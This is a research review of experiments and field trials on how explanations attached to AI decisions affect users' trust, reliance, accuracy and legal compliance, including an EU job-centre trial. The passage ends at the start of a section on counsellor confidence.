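# Field evidence on how explanations of AI decisions affect trust, legal compliance and system performance

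## Explanations, trust, compliance and performance: what they mean and how they are measured

An explanation of an AI decision is information, given with a system's output, about why the system produced it. It can be a ranked list of factors, a stated reason, a highlighted area of an image or a cited source. Banks, hospitals, public offices and online services attach explanations to AI outputs in the hope that people will trust the systems to the right degree, that the organisation will meet its legal duties, and that decisions and systems will improve. In much of the research on these effects, volunteers make practice decisions on a screen. Field research studies people who encounter explanations from deployed systems in their own work or daily life.

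Employment offices in several countries use models to predict which job seekers risk long-term unemployment, and give priority for support to those at highest predicted risk (*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, 2026). *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) studied one such service in the European Union. When a newly unemployed person registers, a counsellor sees a risk score and a label of low, medium or high. At some job centres the counsellor also sees six factors that affected the score. Either way, the counsellor may keep or replace the label.

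If counsellors who see the factors keep the model's label more often, they may be accepting good advice they would otherwise have rejected, or they may be dropping justified doubts. The office cannot tell which from the rate at which they keep the label.

### Kinds of explanation

The six factors are a feature attribution, an explanation that shows how much each input raised or lowered a prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the most used method. SHAP attributes the difference between the model's average prediction and its prediction for the case at hand to the inputs.

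Take an invented model with two inputs, age and months out of work. Its average predicted risk is 0.30, and for one woman it predicts 0.70. Someone who knew only her age would expect a prediction of 0.50, and someone who knew only her months out of work would expect 0.40. If age comes first, it adds 0.20 and the months add the remaining 0.20. If the months come first, they add 0.10 and age adds 0.30. SHAP averages over the two orders: age gets 0.25, the months get 0.15, and together they make up the 0.40 that needed explaining. With more inputs the rule is the same:

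prediction = average prediction + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

Here φᵢ is the average change in the prediction when input i is added, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), a survey, gives a credit example in which the average prediction of default was 0.53 and the prediction for one loan was 1.00. The loan's current unpaid balance accounted for 0.36 of the 0.47 gap. According to the same survey, k inputs form 2ᵏ combinations, so software usually approximates the values.

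A SHAP value describes the model, not the labour market. A value of 0.25 for age means that the model relies on age, but age may not be what keeps the woman out of work. The value also does not show how the prediction would change if one of her circumstances changed. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the decision to change. A rejected loan applicant might learn, for example, that the bank would have approved the same application with 3,000 euros less in existing debt.

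For images, the inputs are areas of the picture. LIME, an attribution method older than SHAP, divides the picture into patches, replaces some of them with an average of the neighbouring pixels, and fits a simple formula to the resulting changes in the model's output. A program can then highlight the patches with the largest weights in that formula.

Systems built on language models can explain an answer in plain language or cite the documents behind it. A citation lets readers check the answer against its source, which a written reason alone does not. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who made more use of the AI's explanations reported relying on the system more, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. This is a correlation, and it may only mean that sceptical people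 are more likely to consult the evidence.

An interpretable model, such as a five-line scoring sheet, is simple enough for its user to follow directly, so it needs no separate explanation. Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model "is the model itself". They used approximations to explain complex models because those models often predict better. Other researchers argue that a simple model of similar accuracy often exists but is hard to find.

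### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

Unless an explanation is the model itself, it is a simplified account of what the model did, and it can be wrong. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the output, regardless of how plausible it sounds.

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which explanations looked sensible but had played no part in producing the answers they explained. About 300 people online judged whether university students would graduate or drop out, with help from a simulated AI. The researchers fixed its fifteen answers in advance and made four of them wrong, so that its accuracy would be close to the participants' own. For half of the participants, a separate rule then picked the three facts about the student that best fitted each answer. These reasons looked sensible for the wrong answers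 as well as the right ones.

According to earlier work that *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises, people given long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic.

Even a faithful explanation can mislead by leaving out relevant factors. When the employment service's model rated someone as high risk, the counsellor's panel listed the six factors that had raised the estimated risk most and none that had lowered it.

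### Who receives explanations

The counsellor is an employee who uses the system at work, and the job seeker is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. They need different things from an explanation. Employees with expertise of their own mostly want to know why the model's prediction differs from their intuition, and care less about how the model works, according to a researcher whose work is reported in MIT's *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers*. A decision subject needs a reason they can understand, contest or act on, and the law sometimes requires one. *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions* notes, for example, that regulation increasingly requires lenders to justify refusing credit.

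Consumers see explanations in services they use for their own purposes, for instance next to a recommended film or in a security warning. Engineers use explanations to find faults in a model. Regulators read them to check whether the organisation has met its duties, as do auditors working for either the regulator or the organisation.

Many explanation methods were designed for developers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reviews such methods for systems that combine several types of data, such as photographs and text. Researchers judge these methods by faithfulness and seldom test them with the people who must act on the advice, so a method can be faithful without helping a counsellor.

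### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, namely whether the person follows the system's advice or overrides it. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) stresses that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. A clerk short of time may follow a system she distrusts, and a self-assured expert may override one he trusts.

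The trust people report is only loosely related to how they act on an AI's advice. In the student drop-out experiment, the correlation between reported trust and the rate of agreement with the AI was 0.25. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found a correlation of 0.425 between stated reliance and following the advice. Squaring these figures shows that what people said accounted for about 6% and 18% of the variation in what they did. Spillner and colleagues also found that participants who felt they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI but did not rely on it less. So if users report more trust in a survey after a company adds explanations, that is weak evidence that their behavior has changed and no evidence that it has improved.

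Whether reliance is good depends on whether the advice was right. Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means overriding advice that is right. As rates:

over-reliance = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice

under-reliance = right advice overridden ÷ all right advice

Calibrated trust is trust or reliance that is high where the system is right and low where it is wrong. A simple measure for behaviour is the gap between two shares:

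calibration gap = share of right advice followed − share of wrong advice followed

The gap is 100 percentage points for a person who always picks out the errors, and zero for a person who follows everything or decides by tossing a coin.

### A worked example with 100 cases

Suppose a worker decides 100 yes/no cases with an AI that is right in 80 of them. Without explanations, she follows the AI in 72 of the 80 cases where it is right and in 12 of the 20 where it is wrong. With explanations, those numbers rise to 76 and 16. Because there are only two possible answers, she is right whenever she overrides wrong advice.

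| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 12 | 16 |
| Agreement with the AI | 84% | 92% |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 5% |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 80% |
| Calibration gap | 30 points | 15 points |
| Correct final decisions | 72 + 8 = 80 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

The worker's agreement with the AI rises by eight points, but her accuracy does not change, because she now accepts four good recommendations and four bad ones that she used to reject. A manager who saw only the agreement rate would report a success, even though adoption figures do not measure benefit.

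If wrongly denying someone support does more harm than wrongly granting it, the four lost cases may also matter more or less than the four gained, depending on which kind of error each case involves.

The worker also does no better in either column than the AI would do alone. Schoeffer and colleagues call it complementarity when a person's involvement makes the final decisions better than the AI's own, which is the usual argument for keeping a person in charge. Involving a person can easily fail to achieve this. In the drop-out experiment, the simulated AI was right 73% of the time, and so were the participants who had its advice.

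The same agreement rate can produce very different results. Schoeffer and colleagues describe an AI that is right in seven of ten decisions and a person who follows it in seven. All ten decisions are correct if the person follows exactly the seven right recommendations, but only four are correct if the person follows all three wrong ones and four right ones. Too much agreement also limits accuracy. A worker who follows 92 of 100 recommendations when only 80 are right must follow at least 12 wrong ones, so she can get at most 88 cases right.

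Accuracy alone can also mislead. When advice is right more often than wrong, people gain by following more of it, even if they cannot tell which advice is good. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that was right in 75% of cases. Explanations raised people's accuracy by making them follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The same behavior would lower accuracy if the AI became unreliable, so studies should report over-reliance and under-reliance alongside accuracy.

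Researchers define reliance in different ways. Schoeffer and colleagues reserve "over-reliance" for an agreement rate above the AI's accuracy. By that standard, the worker in the table over-relies in both columns, since 84 and 92 both exceed 80. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. This excludes cases where the two match, because a counsellor who would have said "high risk" anyway has not relied on the AI. The second definition is more exact, but it requires a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. Laboratory studies can ask for this, but many workplaces don't, so reliance and coincidental agreement look the same in their logs.

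### Three separate causal claims

The hopes behind explanations amount to three claims about cause and effect, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

The calibration claim is that explanations lead people to follow more of an AI's correct advice and less of its incorrect advice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest this could happen because people weigh the effort of checking the advice against what they stand to gain. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when it makes the AI's mistakes easier to spot. An explanation that only makes the advice look well founded would instead produce the pattern in the table.

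To test this claim, researchers have to compare the same advice with and without the explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) does so by showing the prediction and the explanation at separate stages of the same decision. Many real deployments change several things at once, such as the model, the screen and the staff training. Researchers cannot tell what the explanation contributed to the effect of such a bundled treatment.

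The compliance claim is that explanations secure regulatory compliance, meaning that the organisation meets its legal duties, especially the duty to give reasons for automated decisions. Testing this claim requires comparing the reasons given to the people affected with the reasons the law requires. Trust scores and error rates provide little evidence for it. Regulatory compliance differs from rule-following, which means that users obey the rules of a platform or an employer. If people break a forum's rules less often after moderators start giving reasons for removing posts, rule-following has improved, but the forum may still be breaching its own legal duties.

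The performance claim is that explanations lead to better results, such as fewer errors, less time per case or lower costs. Explanations could help employees make better decisions, or help engineers discover that a model relies on information it shouldn't use and fix it. Users don't need to see the explanations that engineers use this way.

### What makes a study a field study

Three tests show how close a study comes to real use.

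- **Real users:** the participants would use the system anyway, as part of their job or as customers of the service.
- **Real stakes:** the decisions take effect for someone.
- **Real outcomes:** the researchers measure what later happened, and do not stop at opinions or clicks.

The employment service study passes all three tests. As part of their official duties, counsellors assessed people who had come to register, and the researchers later collected data on who had stayed unemployed. The drop-out experiment fails the first two tests because its participants were recruited online and imagined that they worked in a student support office. It partly passes the third, on outcomes, because the researchers scored the answers against what had happened to real students, although no answer could affect any student.

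Few studies of reliance come close to meeting the first test. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Twenty recruited lay people or paid online workers, and about seven used a simulated AI.

A study can pass the three tests and still provide little evidence about causes if nobody controlled who saw the explanations. A field experiment adds that control by randomly varying what people see while they do their real work or use a real service. When an online service runs a field experiment on its own users, it is called an A/B test. In offices, researchers often use cluster randomisation, which assigns whole offices or teams to a condition instead of single people or cases. This keeps people from seeing the other condition on a colleague's screen, but it leaves few independent units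 to compare. Wan and colleagues, for example, had 156 counsellors in only six job centres.

Outcomes are usually the hardest of the three to get. They take time, since a person doesn't count as long-term unemployed until a year has passed. The decision can also change the outcome used to check it. If a counsellor rates someone as high risk and the resulting extra support helps that person into a job, the prediction will look wrong in the records.

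## Controlled experiments on explanations

In controlled experiments, researchers avoid missing outcomes by choosing cases whose answers they already know. They can give every participant the same correct and incorrect advice and show the explanation to only half of them. These experiments offer the clearest evidence on how explanations change reliance, and researchers compare results from real workplaces with them.

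### Two theories of how explanations act

One theory is that an explanation gives people something to check. If an AI flags a circuit board as defective and highlights one corner, an inspector can look at that corner and see whether the fault is real or a speck of dust. Based on this idea, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) predicts that experts who see explanations will follow correct advice more often, and overrule wrong advice more often, than experts who see only the AI's output.

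The rival theory is that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this could work. People may take the mere presence of an explanation as evidence that the system is trustworthy, or the explanation may make them feel that they understand, and they then look less closely at the case. Either way, the explanation's content matters little, so people would agree with the AI more often whether it is right or wrong.

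| Theory | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations let people check | Rises | Falls | Widens |
| Explanations signal competence | Rises | Rises | Changes little |

Both theories predict more agreement with right advice, so only the cases with wrong advice can separate them. Overall accuracy is a poor test. For a yes/no decision,

change in accuracy = p × R − (1 − p) × W

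where p is the share of the AI's advice that is right, R is the rise in the share of right advice followed, and W is the rise in the share of wrong advice followed. In the earlier example of 100 cases, R was 5 points and W was 20, which is why accuracy stayed at 80%. Now suppose that explanations raise agreement by 10 points on right and wrong advice alike. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, accuracy goes up by 8 − 2 = 6 points, although nobody has become better at spotting errors. With an AI that is right half the time, accuracy doesn't move.

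The two processes can also occur together. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people online to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than 15,000 dollars. Everyone saw an AI's estimate, and about half also saw SHAP values. The researchers counted how often people gave up a correct first judgement for a wrong recommendation. In their statistical model, people who found the system more transparent made this mistake less often, other things being equal (−0.255). But they also trusted the AI's competence more and assigned it more of the responsibility, and both attitudes were associated with more of these mistakes (+0.211 and +0.217). On balance, greater perceived transparency was associated with slightly more of these mistakes (the three figures sum to +0.173).

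Only the first link in that chain, that explanations made the system seem somewhat more transparent, comes from random assignment. The other links come from comparing people who happened to feel differently about the system, which is weaker evidence about causes.

### Early experiments and meta-analyses

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared how well people made two-choice decisions from real-world data unaided, with AI predictions, and with predictions plus explanations. The predictions tended to help, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. According to *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations led people to accept more wrong recommendations without improving the joint performance of person and AI. This is roughly what one would expect if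 people take explanations as a sign of competence.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes other experiments in which people did better with explanations than with the AI's recommendations alone, but never better than the AI by itself. People could have achieved those gains by accepting more of the AI's advice, so the experiments are not good evidence that anyone was checking it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People working with an AI did clearly better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). Neither result differed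 significantly according to whether the AI came with an explanation, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to give explanations less attention.

That advice goes a little further than the evidence. The analysis compares experiments that included explanations with other experiments that did not, and these also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. It measures performance, not reliance. The three researchers suspect that the effect of an explanation depends on the type of AI, but they had too few experiments to test this.

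Haag (2026) makes a more direct comparison in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a meta-analysis of studies on explainable AI (XAI). People who received AI advice with explanations outperformed people with no support, but the explanations added only a small gain over AI advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true average may be smaller still. The type of explanation did not significantly change the result.

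The newest synthesis is more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which contained 1,955 results. As in the 2024 synthesis, people performed better with an AI than without one (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). Unlike in 2024, the gain over unaided work was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

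Explanations from language models may be more useful than the charts that dominated earlier research. But the baseline here is a person working without AI, and experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in ways that matter more than the explanations do. The researchers tested many features of the experiments one at a time, without correcting for the number of tests, and present the results as leads for new experiments.

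The average effect on trust looks clearer. Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. But people's stated trust is only loosely related to their behaviour, so this is weak evidence about whether they rely on the right advice.

### Recent online experiments

Hunsicker and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk, using each applicant's CV and an AI's suitability score. For three applicants the score was accurate, and for the other three it was 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five qualifications had affected the score. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well. For example, the chart showed one applicant's final grade as a strong negative, although the CV showed that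 it was above average. Participants who compared the chart with the CV should therefore have been able to catch the mistake easily.

Participants who saw the chart stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who did not. The chart made little difference when scores were accurate. Those who saw it also reported understanding the system better, at 3.04 on a five-point scale compared with 2.58. The researchers found the effect on inaccurate scores in an exploratory analysis, not in a test of their original hypothesis, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that people use an explanation to check advice whenever they can.

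In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of data. Explanations also made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Under the formula above, accuracy rises by half as much as agreement when 75% of the advice is right, so an increase in agreement of about four points would be enough to produce the smaller gain, and about eight points the larger.

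In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations written by a language model raised participants' scores much more than explanations written by experts. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%, well below the AI's own accuracy. Adding a model-written explanation raised the score to 72.5%, while adding an expert-written one raised it to 55.5%. Showing the AI's probabilities did not help.

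Participants who saw model-written explanations also recovered from the AI's wrong answers more often than the 27.5% rate among those who saw only answers, but still less than half the time. To score 72.5% overall, they must therefore have accepted more than 87.5% of the right answers, compared with 62.5% without explanations. At least 15 of the 24 points gained came from accepting more right answers, and at most 9 from catching errors. Participants failed to correct most wrong answers even though the task was favourable for checking, since an LSAT explanation sets out an argument that a reader can follow and test against the question.

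Well-written explanations do not necessarily improve people's decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only an AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. About the same proportion did so with neutrally worded explanations from a large language model (LLM), but fewer did with explanations designed to persuade.

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, had a language model describe explanation charts in words. Their 128 participants reported more understanding (+0.35 on a five-point scale) and more trust (+0.26) with the text than with the charts alone. The researchers did not measure whether the text improved participants' decisions. Given the results of the job-applicant experiment, higher reported understanding is not clearly a benefit.

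Unlike an AI's explanation of its answer, sources can lead people to evidence from outside the AI. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while verifiable sources reduced over-reliance on wrong ones.

*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) tested explanations with 21 online workers and a system that writes answers from retrieved documents. The workers compared pairs of answers, one well supported and one of limited quality, and said which they trusted more. Without explanations, they chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons. After seeing information about the answers' sources, the support for individual statements or the topics left out, they chose it in 165. Links between individual statements and their sources changed the most minds. For questions of taste, such as which film is best, some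 workers dismissed the sources as irrelevant.

However, these explanations were always truthful and sometimes nearly gave the answer away. Workers read, for example, that an unsupported answer had "no traceable origin". The experiment shows that people often heed an accurate warning, which is easier than opening a cited document and finding that it doesn't support the claim. Every worker also judged each pair first without the explanation and then with it, so some of the change may come from taking a second look.

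### Professionals and real materials

Senoner and colleagues ran their first experiment at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. They gave 48 employees 35 minutes to approve or reject all 200 circuit boards in a set of photographs, 28 of which were defective. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from an AI. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap, which highlights where the AI suspects a defect. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays under the same two conditions.

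Because most of the images showed nothing wrong, the researchers used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faultless cases people passed and the share of faulty cases they caught. The last two rows of the table follow from the researchers' figures for overruled advice.

| | Factory: score only | Factory: with heatmap | Radiology: score only | Radiology: with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
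| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice followed | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |
| Calibration gap | 79.9 points | 95.5 points | 30.1 points | 32.9 points |

In the factory, workers with heatmaps accepted more of the AI's correct advice and less of its wrong advice, as the checking theory predicts. They caught 93% of the defects, compared with 82% without heatmaps, and spent no more time on each image. Almost three quarters of the workers with heatmaps beat the AI's balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

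The explanations also made the radiologists more accurate, but the radiologists accepted more of the AI's wrong advice as well as more of its correct advice. Both groups caught 90.4% of lesions, so the gain came entirely from clearing more of the healthy X-rays, where the AI was usually right. Senoner and colleagues rightly present the two experiments as consistent evidence that explanations improve performance, but the results suggest that explanations worked differently in each.

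Both results for wrong advice rest on few images, since the AI's published scores imply that it was wrong on only five in each experiment. An unusually clear or misleading heatmap on one or two of them could have shifted the figures considerably.

A smaller study found large differences between individuals. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a foetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days on their own, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days when they also saw explanations comparing parts of the scan with images from the model's training data. With so few participants, the effect of adding explanations was too small to distinguish from chance. The model alone was off by 9.4 days, so most of the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had followed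 it more closely.

Explanations made the clinicians slightly more confident but did not significantly change their average trust or reliance. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some made larger errors with explanations than without. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit. The clinicians went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice could account for part of any change. Still, workforce averages may hide effects that a manager would want to know.

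Doctors' trust in an AI can also rise without becoming better calibrated. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that explanations raised clinicians' trust in an AI's diagnoses by 17.5% compared with the diagnoses alone. But when clinicians could also see how certain the AI was, their trust scores were almost the same for low-confidence diagnoses (6.96) as for high-confidence ones (6.95).

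The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that trust or confidence rose in 24 of 33 assessments and diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies. These counts make the evidence for explanations look stronger than it is. One of the improvements, from 82.5% to 88.5% in neurosurgical diagnosis, came from AI assistance that included explanations, so the AI's advice may account for most of the gain.

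### Why the results differ

How much an explanation helps depends a good deal on how easy it is to check. A factory worker can compare a highlighted component with the picture of a faultless board in seconds. A radiologist who looks where the heatmap points still has to decide whether a faint shadow is a lesion, which is the difficult part. A bar chart of SHAP values is even harder to check, because it shows the weight of each factor but not whether that weight is reasonable. This fits the argument by Vasconcelos and colleagues that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make errors easier to find.

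People must also want to check for errors. The participants who rated job applicants could have found the errors by comparing a one-page chart with a CV, but the chart still shifted their ratings towards the wrong score. Some were psychology students who took part for course credit, and no real applicant's job was at stake. The factory workers had no bonus either, but they were doing a familiar task at their own workplace. The radiologists' pay did not depend on their answers.

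An explanation may also fail because it contains nothing new. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments to estimate how much each explanation could add to what people already knew. Explanations improved decisions when people had to spot deceptive texts, where the highlighted clues were useful. They did little when people had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, because readers could already see most of what the explanations pointed out.

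The evidence is mixed on whether expertise matters, although experts have more knowledge to check the AI against. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) describe one experiment that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI when identifying birds, but 55% alone and 69% with it when detecting fake hotel reviews, which was worse than the AI alone. People who are good at a task seem to be better at knowing when to override the AI. But when Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with untrained online workers, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, close to the 7.7 points for employees. People may need little expertise to use a sufficiently clear explanation.

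The AI's error rate varies widely between experiments, and this alone can change whether explanations appear to help. The AI was wrong on half of the job applicants, a quarter of the used cars, a tenth of the X-rays and one in forty of the circuit boards. An explanation that only makes people agree with the AI more often would look useless with the job applicants and excellent with the circuit boards. Researchers also choose how visible the errors are. Matschak and colleagues' car-price model was 98% accurate, so they altered some of its input data to cause mistakes that people had a fair chance of noticing.

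Judging from these experiments, explanations should have modest effects in a workplace like the employment service. A counsellor who sees six factors behind a risk score has no quick way to test them, and the factors mostly repeat what is in the job seeker's file. Counsellors should agree with the score slightly more often, whether it is right or wrong, and the accuracy of their decisions should hardly change. Larger benefits are more likely where an explanation points to something the user can inspect immediately, such as a component or a quoted passage.

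### What short experiments leave out

Participants in these studies were using the system for the first time, and only briefly. The job-applicant experiment took 13 minutes on average, and the factory and radiology tasks took at most 35 minutes. Someone who uses a system every day for a year may learn where it tends to fail, or may stop reading the explanations after the first week. Either change could matter more than the effect of first seeing an explanation.

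Workload in the experiments also differs from workload in the field. Heatmaps did not slow down the factory workers or the radiologists, and explanations did not significantly slow the clinicians estimating foetal age, but all of them had only one task. A counsellor reads a panel of factors while talking to a worried job seeker, with other people waiting. Reading the panel takes time away from these people, and an experiment with one task cannot measure that effect.

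Participants also didn't have to answer for their mistakes. Matschak and colleagues found that people who shifted responsibility to the AI followed more of its bad advice, but responsibility had no consequences in that setting. An employee who must justify every override to a supervisor may follow the AI because it is safer, while one who expects blame for a wrong decision may check more carefully than a volunteer would. It is unclear which effect would be stronger, and the answer probably depends on the employer.

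Researchers also choose the mix of cases. In both of Senoner and colleagues' experiments, 14% of the images showed a fault or a lesion, a higher share than participants would normally see at work. The comparison between the groups is fair because both saw the same images, but people who rarely see faults may look less carefully for them.

Finally, using cases with known answers makes these experiments clear but also limits them. When participants judge stored X-rays or invented job applicants, their decisions don't affect anyone's treatment or employment. The 420 papers behind *AutoAnalysis* also do not establish how working with AI affects people's skills or an organisation's performance over time. Explanations that prevent a few errors today could, over several years, teach employees to judge better or leave them less able to judge without explanations.

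## Randomised field experiments with employees who use algorithmic advice

Randomised trials in real workplaces can fill some of these gaps, but researchers rarely use them to test explanations. The editors of *Management Science* chose 39 of 319 submissions for a special issue on people and algorithms. Their *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* lists eight field experiments among the 39, and only one of the eight varied whether employees could see the reasons behind an algorithm's advice.

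The few existing trials had mixed results. Explanations seem to have made some decisions worse at the employment service, and staff at a fashion company did worse with a model they could understand than with one they could not. But loan evaluators corrected an algorithm's mistakes better when they could see the reasons for its output.

### Counsellors at six job centres

The employment service trial ran from October 2019 to June 2020. The three job centres that showed the six SHAP factors had 79 counsellors, and the three that showed only the score and label had 77. In *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) explain that technical limitations forced them to assign whole centres instead of individual counsellors.

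The model had 95 inputs, 89 describing the job seeker and six describing the job centre. Internal rules also required counsellors to look at the rating from the service's older model, so even those without explanations had two model ratings to consider. The panel of factors showed only risk-raising factors for a high rating, only risk-lowering ones for a low rating, and three of each for a medium one. After choosing a final label, counsellors rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5.

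In the first published results, *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs*, Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made counsellors slightly more confident but had a negligible effect on the quality of their decisions. Short experiments with similar charts would suggest much the same. Wan and colleagues (2024) then asked whether the explanations did harm in a particular kind of case, despite the small average effect.

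#### When an explanation clashes with a belief

They start from the premise that counsellors already have beliefs about what keeps people out of work and read the panel as a competing set of beliefs. In an invented example, a job seeker is a 58-year-old graduate who receives a social integration subsidy. The model rates his risk as high, mainly because of his age and the subsidy, but "college education" also appears among the six factors. His counsellor thinks a degree helps people find work, so this item looks like a mistake to her. She concentrates on it, gives less thought to his age and the subsidy, and lowers the rating because of a factor that contributed little to it.

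Wan and colleagues call giving one conspicuous factor more weight than it deserves "causal overattribution". A counsellor without the panel may disagree with the model about graduates just as strongly, but she does not know that the degree affected this rating, so she is more likely to weigh the whole file.

The panel's format makes the mistake easier to make because, as the 2022 paper points out, people easily read a list of contributing factors as a statement about causes in the world. The list is also less stable than it looks. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, SHAP divides the credit between them, and each becomes less likely to make the top six. For example, the service recorded both a person's age and their age group, so age could rank lower than its influence on the model warrants.

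#### How the researchers found the clashing factor

Wan and colleagues inferred counsellors' beliefs, rather than asking about them, from records at the three centres without panels, where no explanation could have influenced anyone. They used LASSO, a form of regression that sets the coefficients of less useful inputs to zero, leaving a short list of the more useful ones.

One regression predicted the model's rating from the job seeker's details and kept nine of them. The subsidy was most strongly associated with a high rating (1.163), followed by being over 56 (0.518) and having left the last job by mutual agreement (0.347). College education had a weak positive association (0.127).

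Another regression predicted whether counsellors lowered, kept or raised the model's label. College education had the largest coefficients, making counsellors more likely to lower the label (0.464) and less likely to raise it (−0.389). It was the only factor that clearly had opposite effects on the model's label and on counsellors' changes to it.

The researchers chose the factor from ratings and overrides, without using the accuracy of the decisions, so they are less likely to have picked it because it gave a striking result. It is less clear what the procedure shows about counsellors' beliefs. A counsellor who lowers graduates' ratings may think that a degree reduces the risk of long-term unemployment, or only that the model exaggerates the risk for graduates. The regression also treats all the counsellors as if they shared one belief.

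#### How much accuracy fell

The main analysis covers 5,728 cases that the model rated as high risk. Wan and colleagues compared the accuracy of counsellors' final labels with what had happened to the job seekers by December 2021. They adjusted for the risk score and the quarter of the year. For cases at the centres without panels, they worked out whether college education would have been among the six factors if the counsellor had seen them. This let them compare similar cases on both sides:

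difference in accuracy = −0.035 − 0.104 × C

Here C is 1 if college education was among the six factors and 0 if it was not. Decisions at the centres with panels were less accurate than at the others, by 3.5 percentage points when college education was absent and 13.9 points when it was present. The figure of −0.104 (standard error 0.030) is the difference between these two gaps.

A further regression separates the cases in which counsellors kept the high rating from those in which they overrode it. Adding up its coefficients gives the following differences in accuracy, in percentage points, between centres with panels and centres without:

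| | College education not among the factors | College education among the factors |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellor kept the high rating | −2.4 | −7.3 |
| Counsellor overrode it | +2.3 | −19.2 |

Most of the damage came from overrides in cases where the panel listed college education. The same regression suggests that the counsellors' doubts about graduates were partly justified. At the centres without panels, overriding a high rating was 43.3 points less accurate than keeping it when college education was not a factor, but only 15.6 points less accurate when it was. At the centres with panels, the gap when college education was a factor was 27.5 points. The panel may have led counsellors to apply these doubts to the wrong graduates.

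These breakdowns are weaker evidence than the overall comparison, because seeing the panel may have changed which kinds of cases counsellors overrode.

#### Confidence

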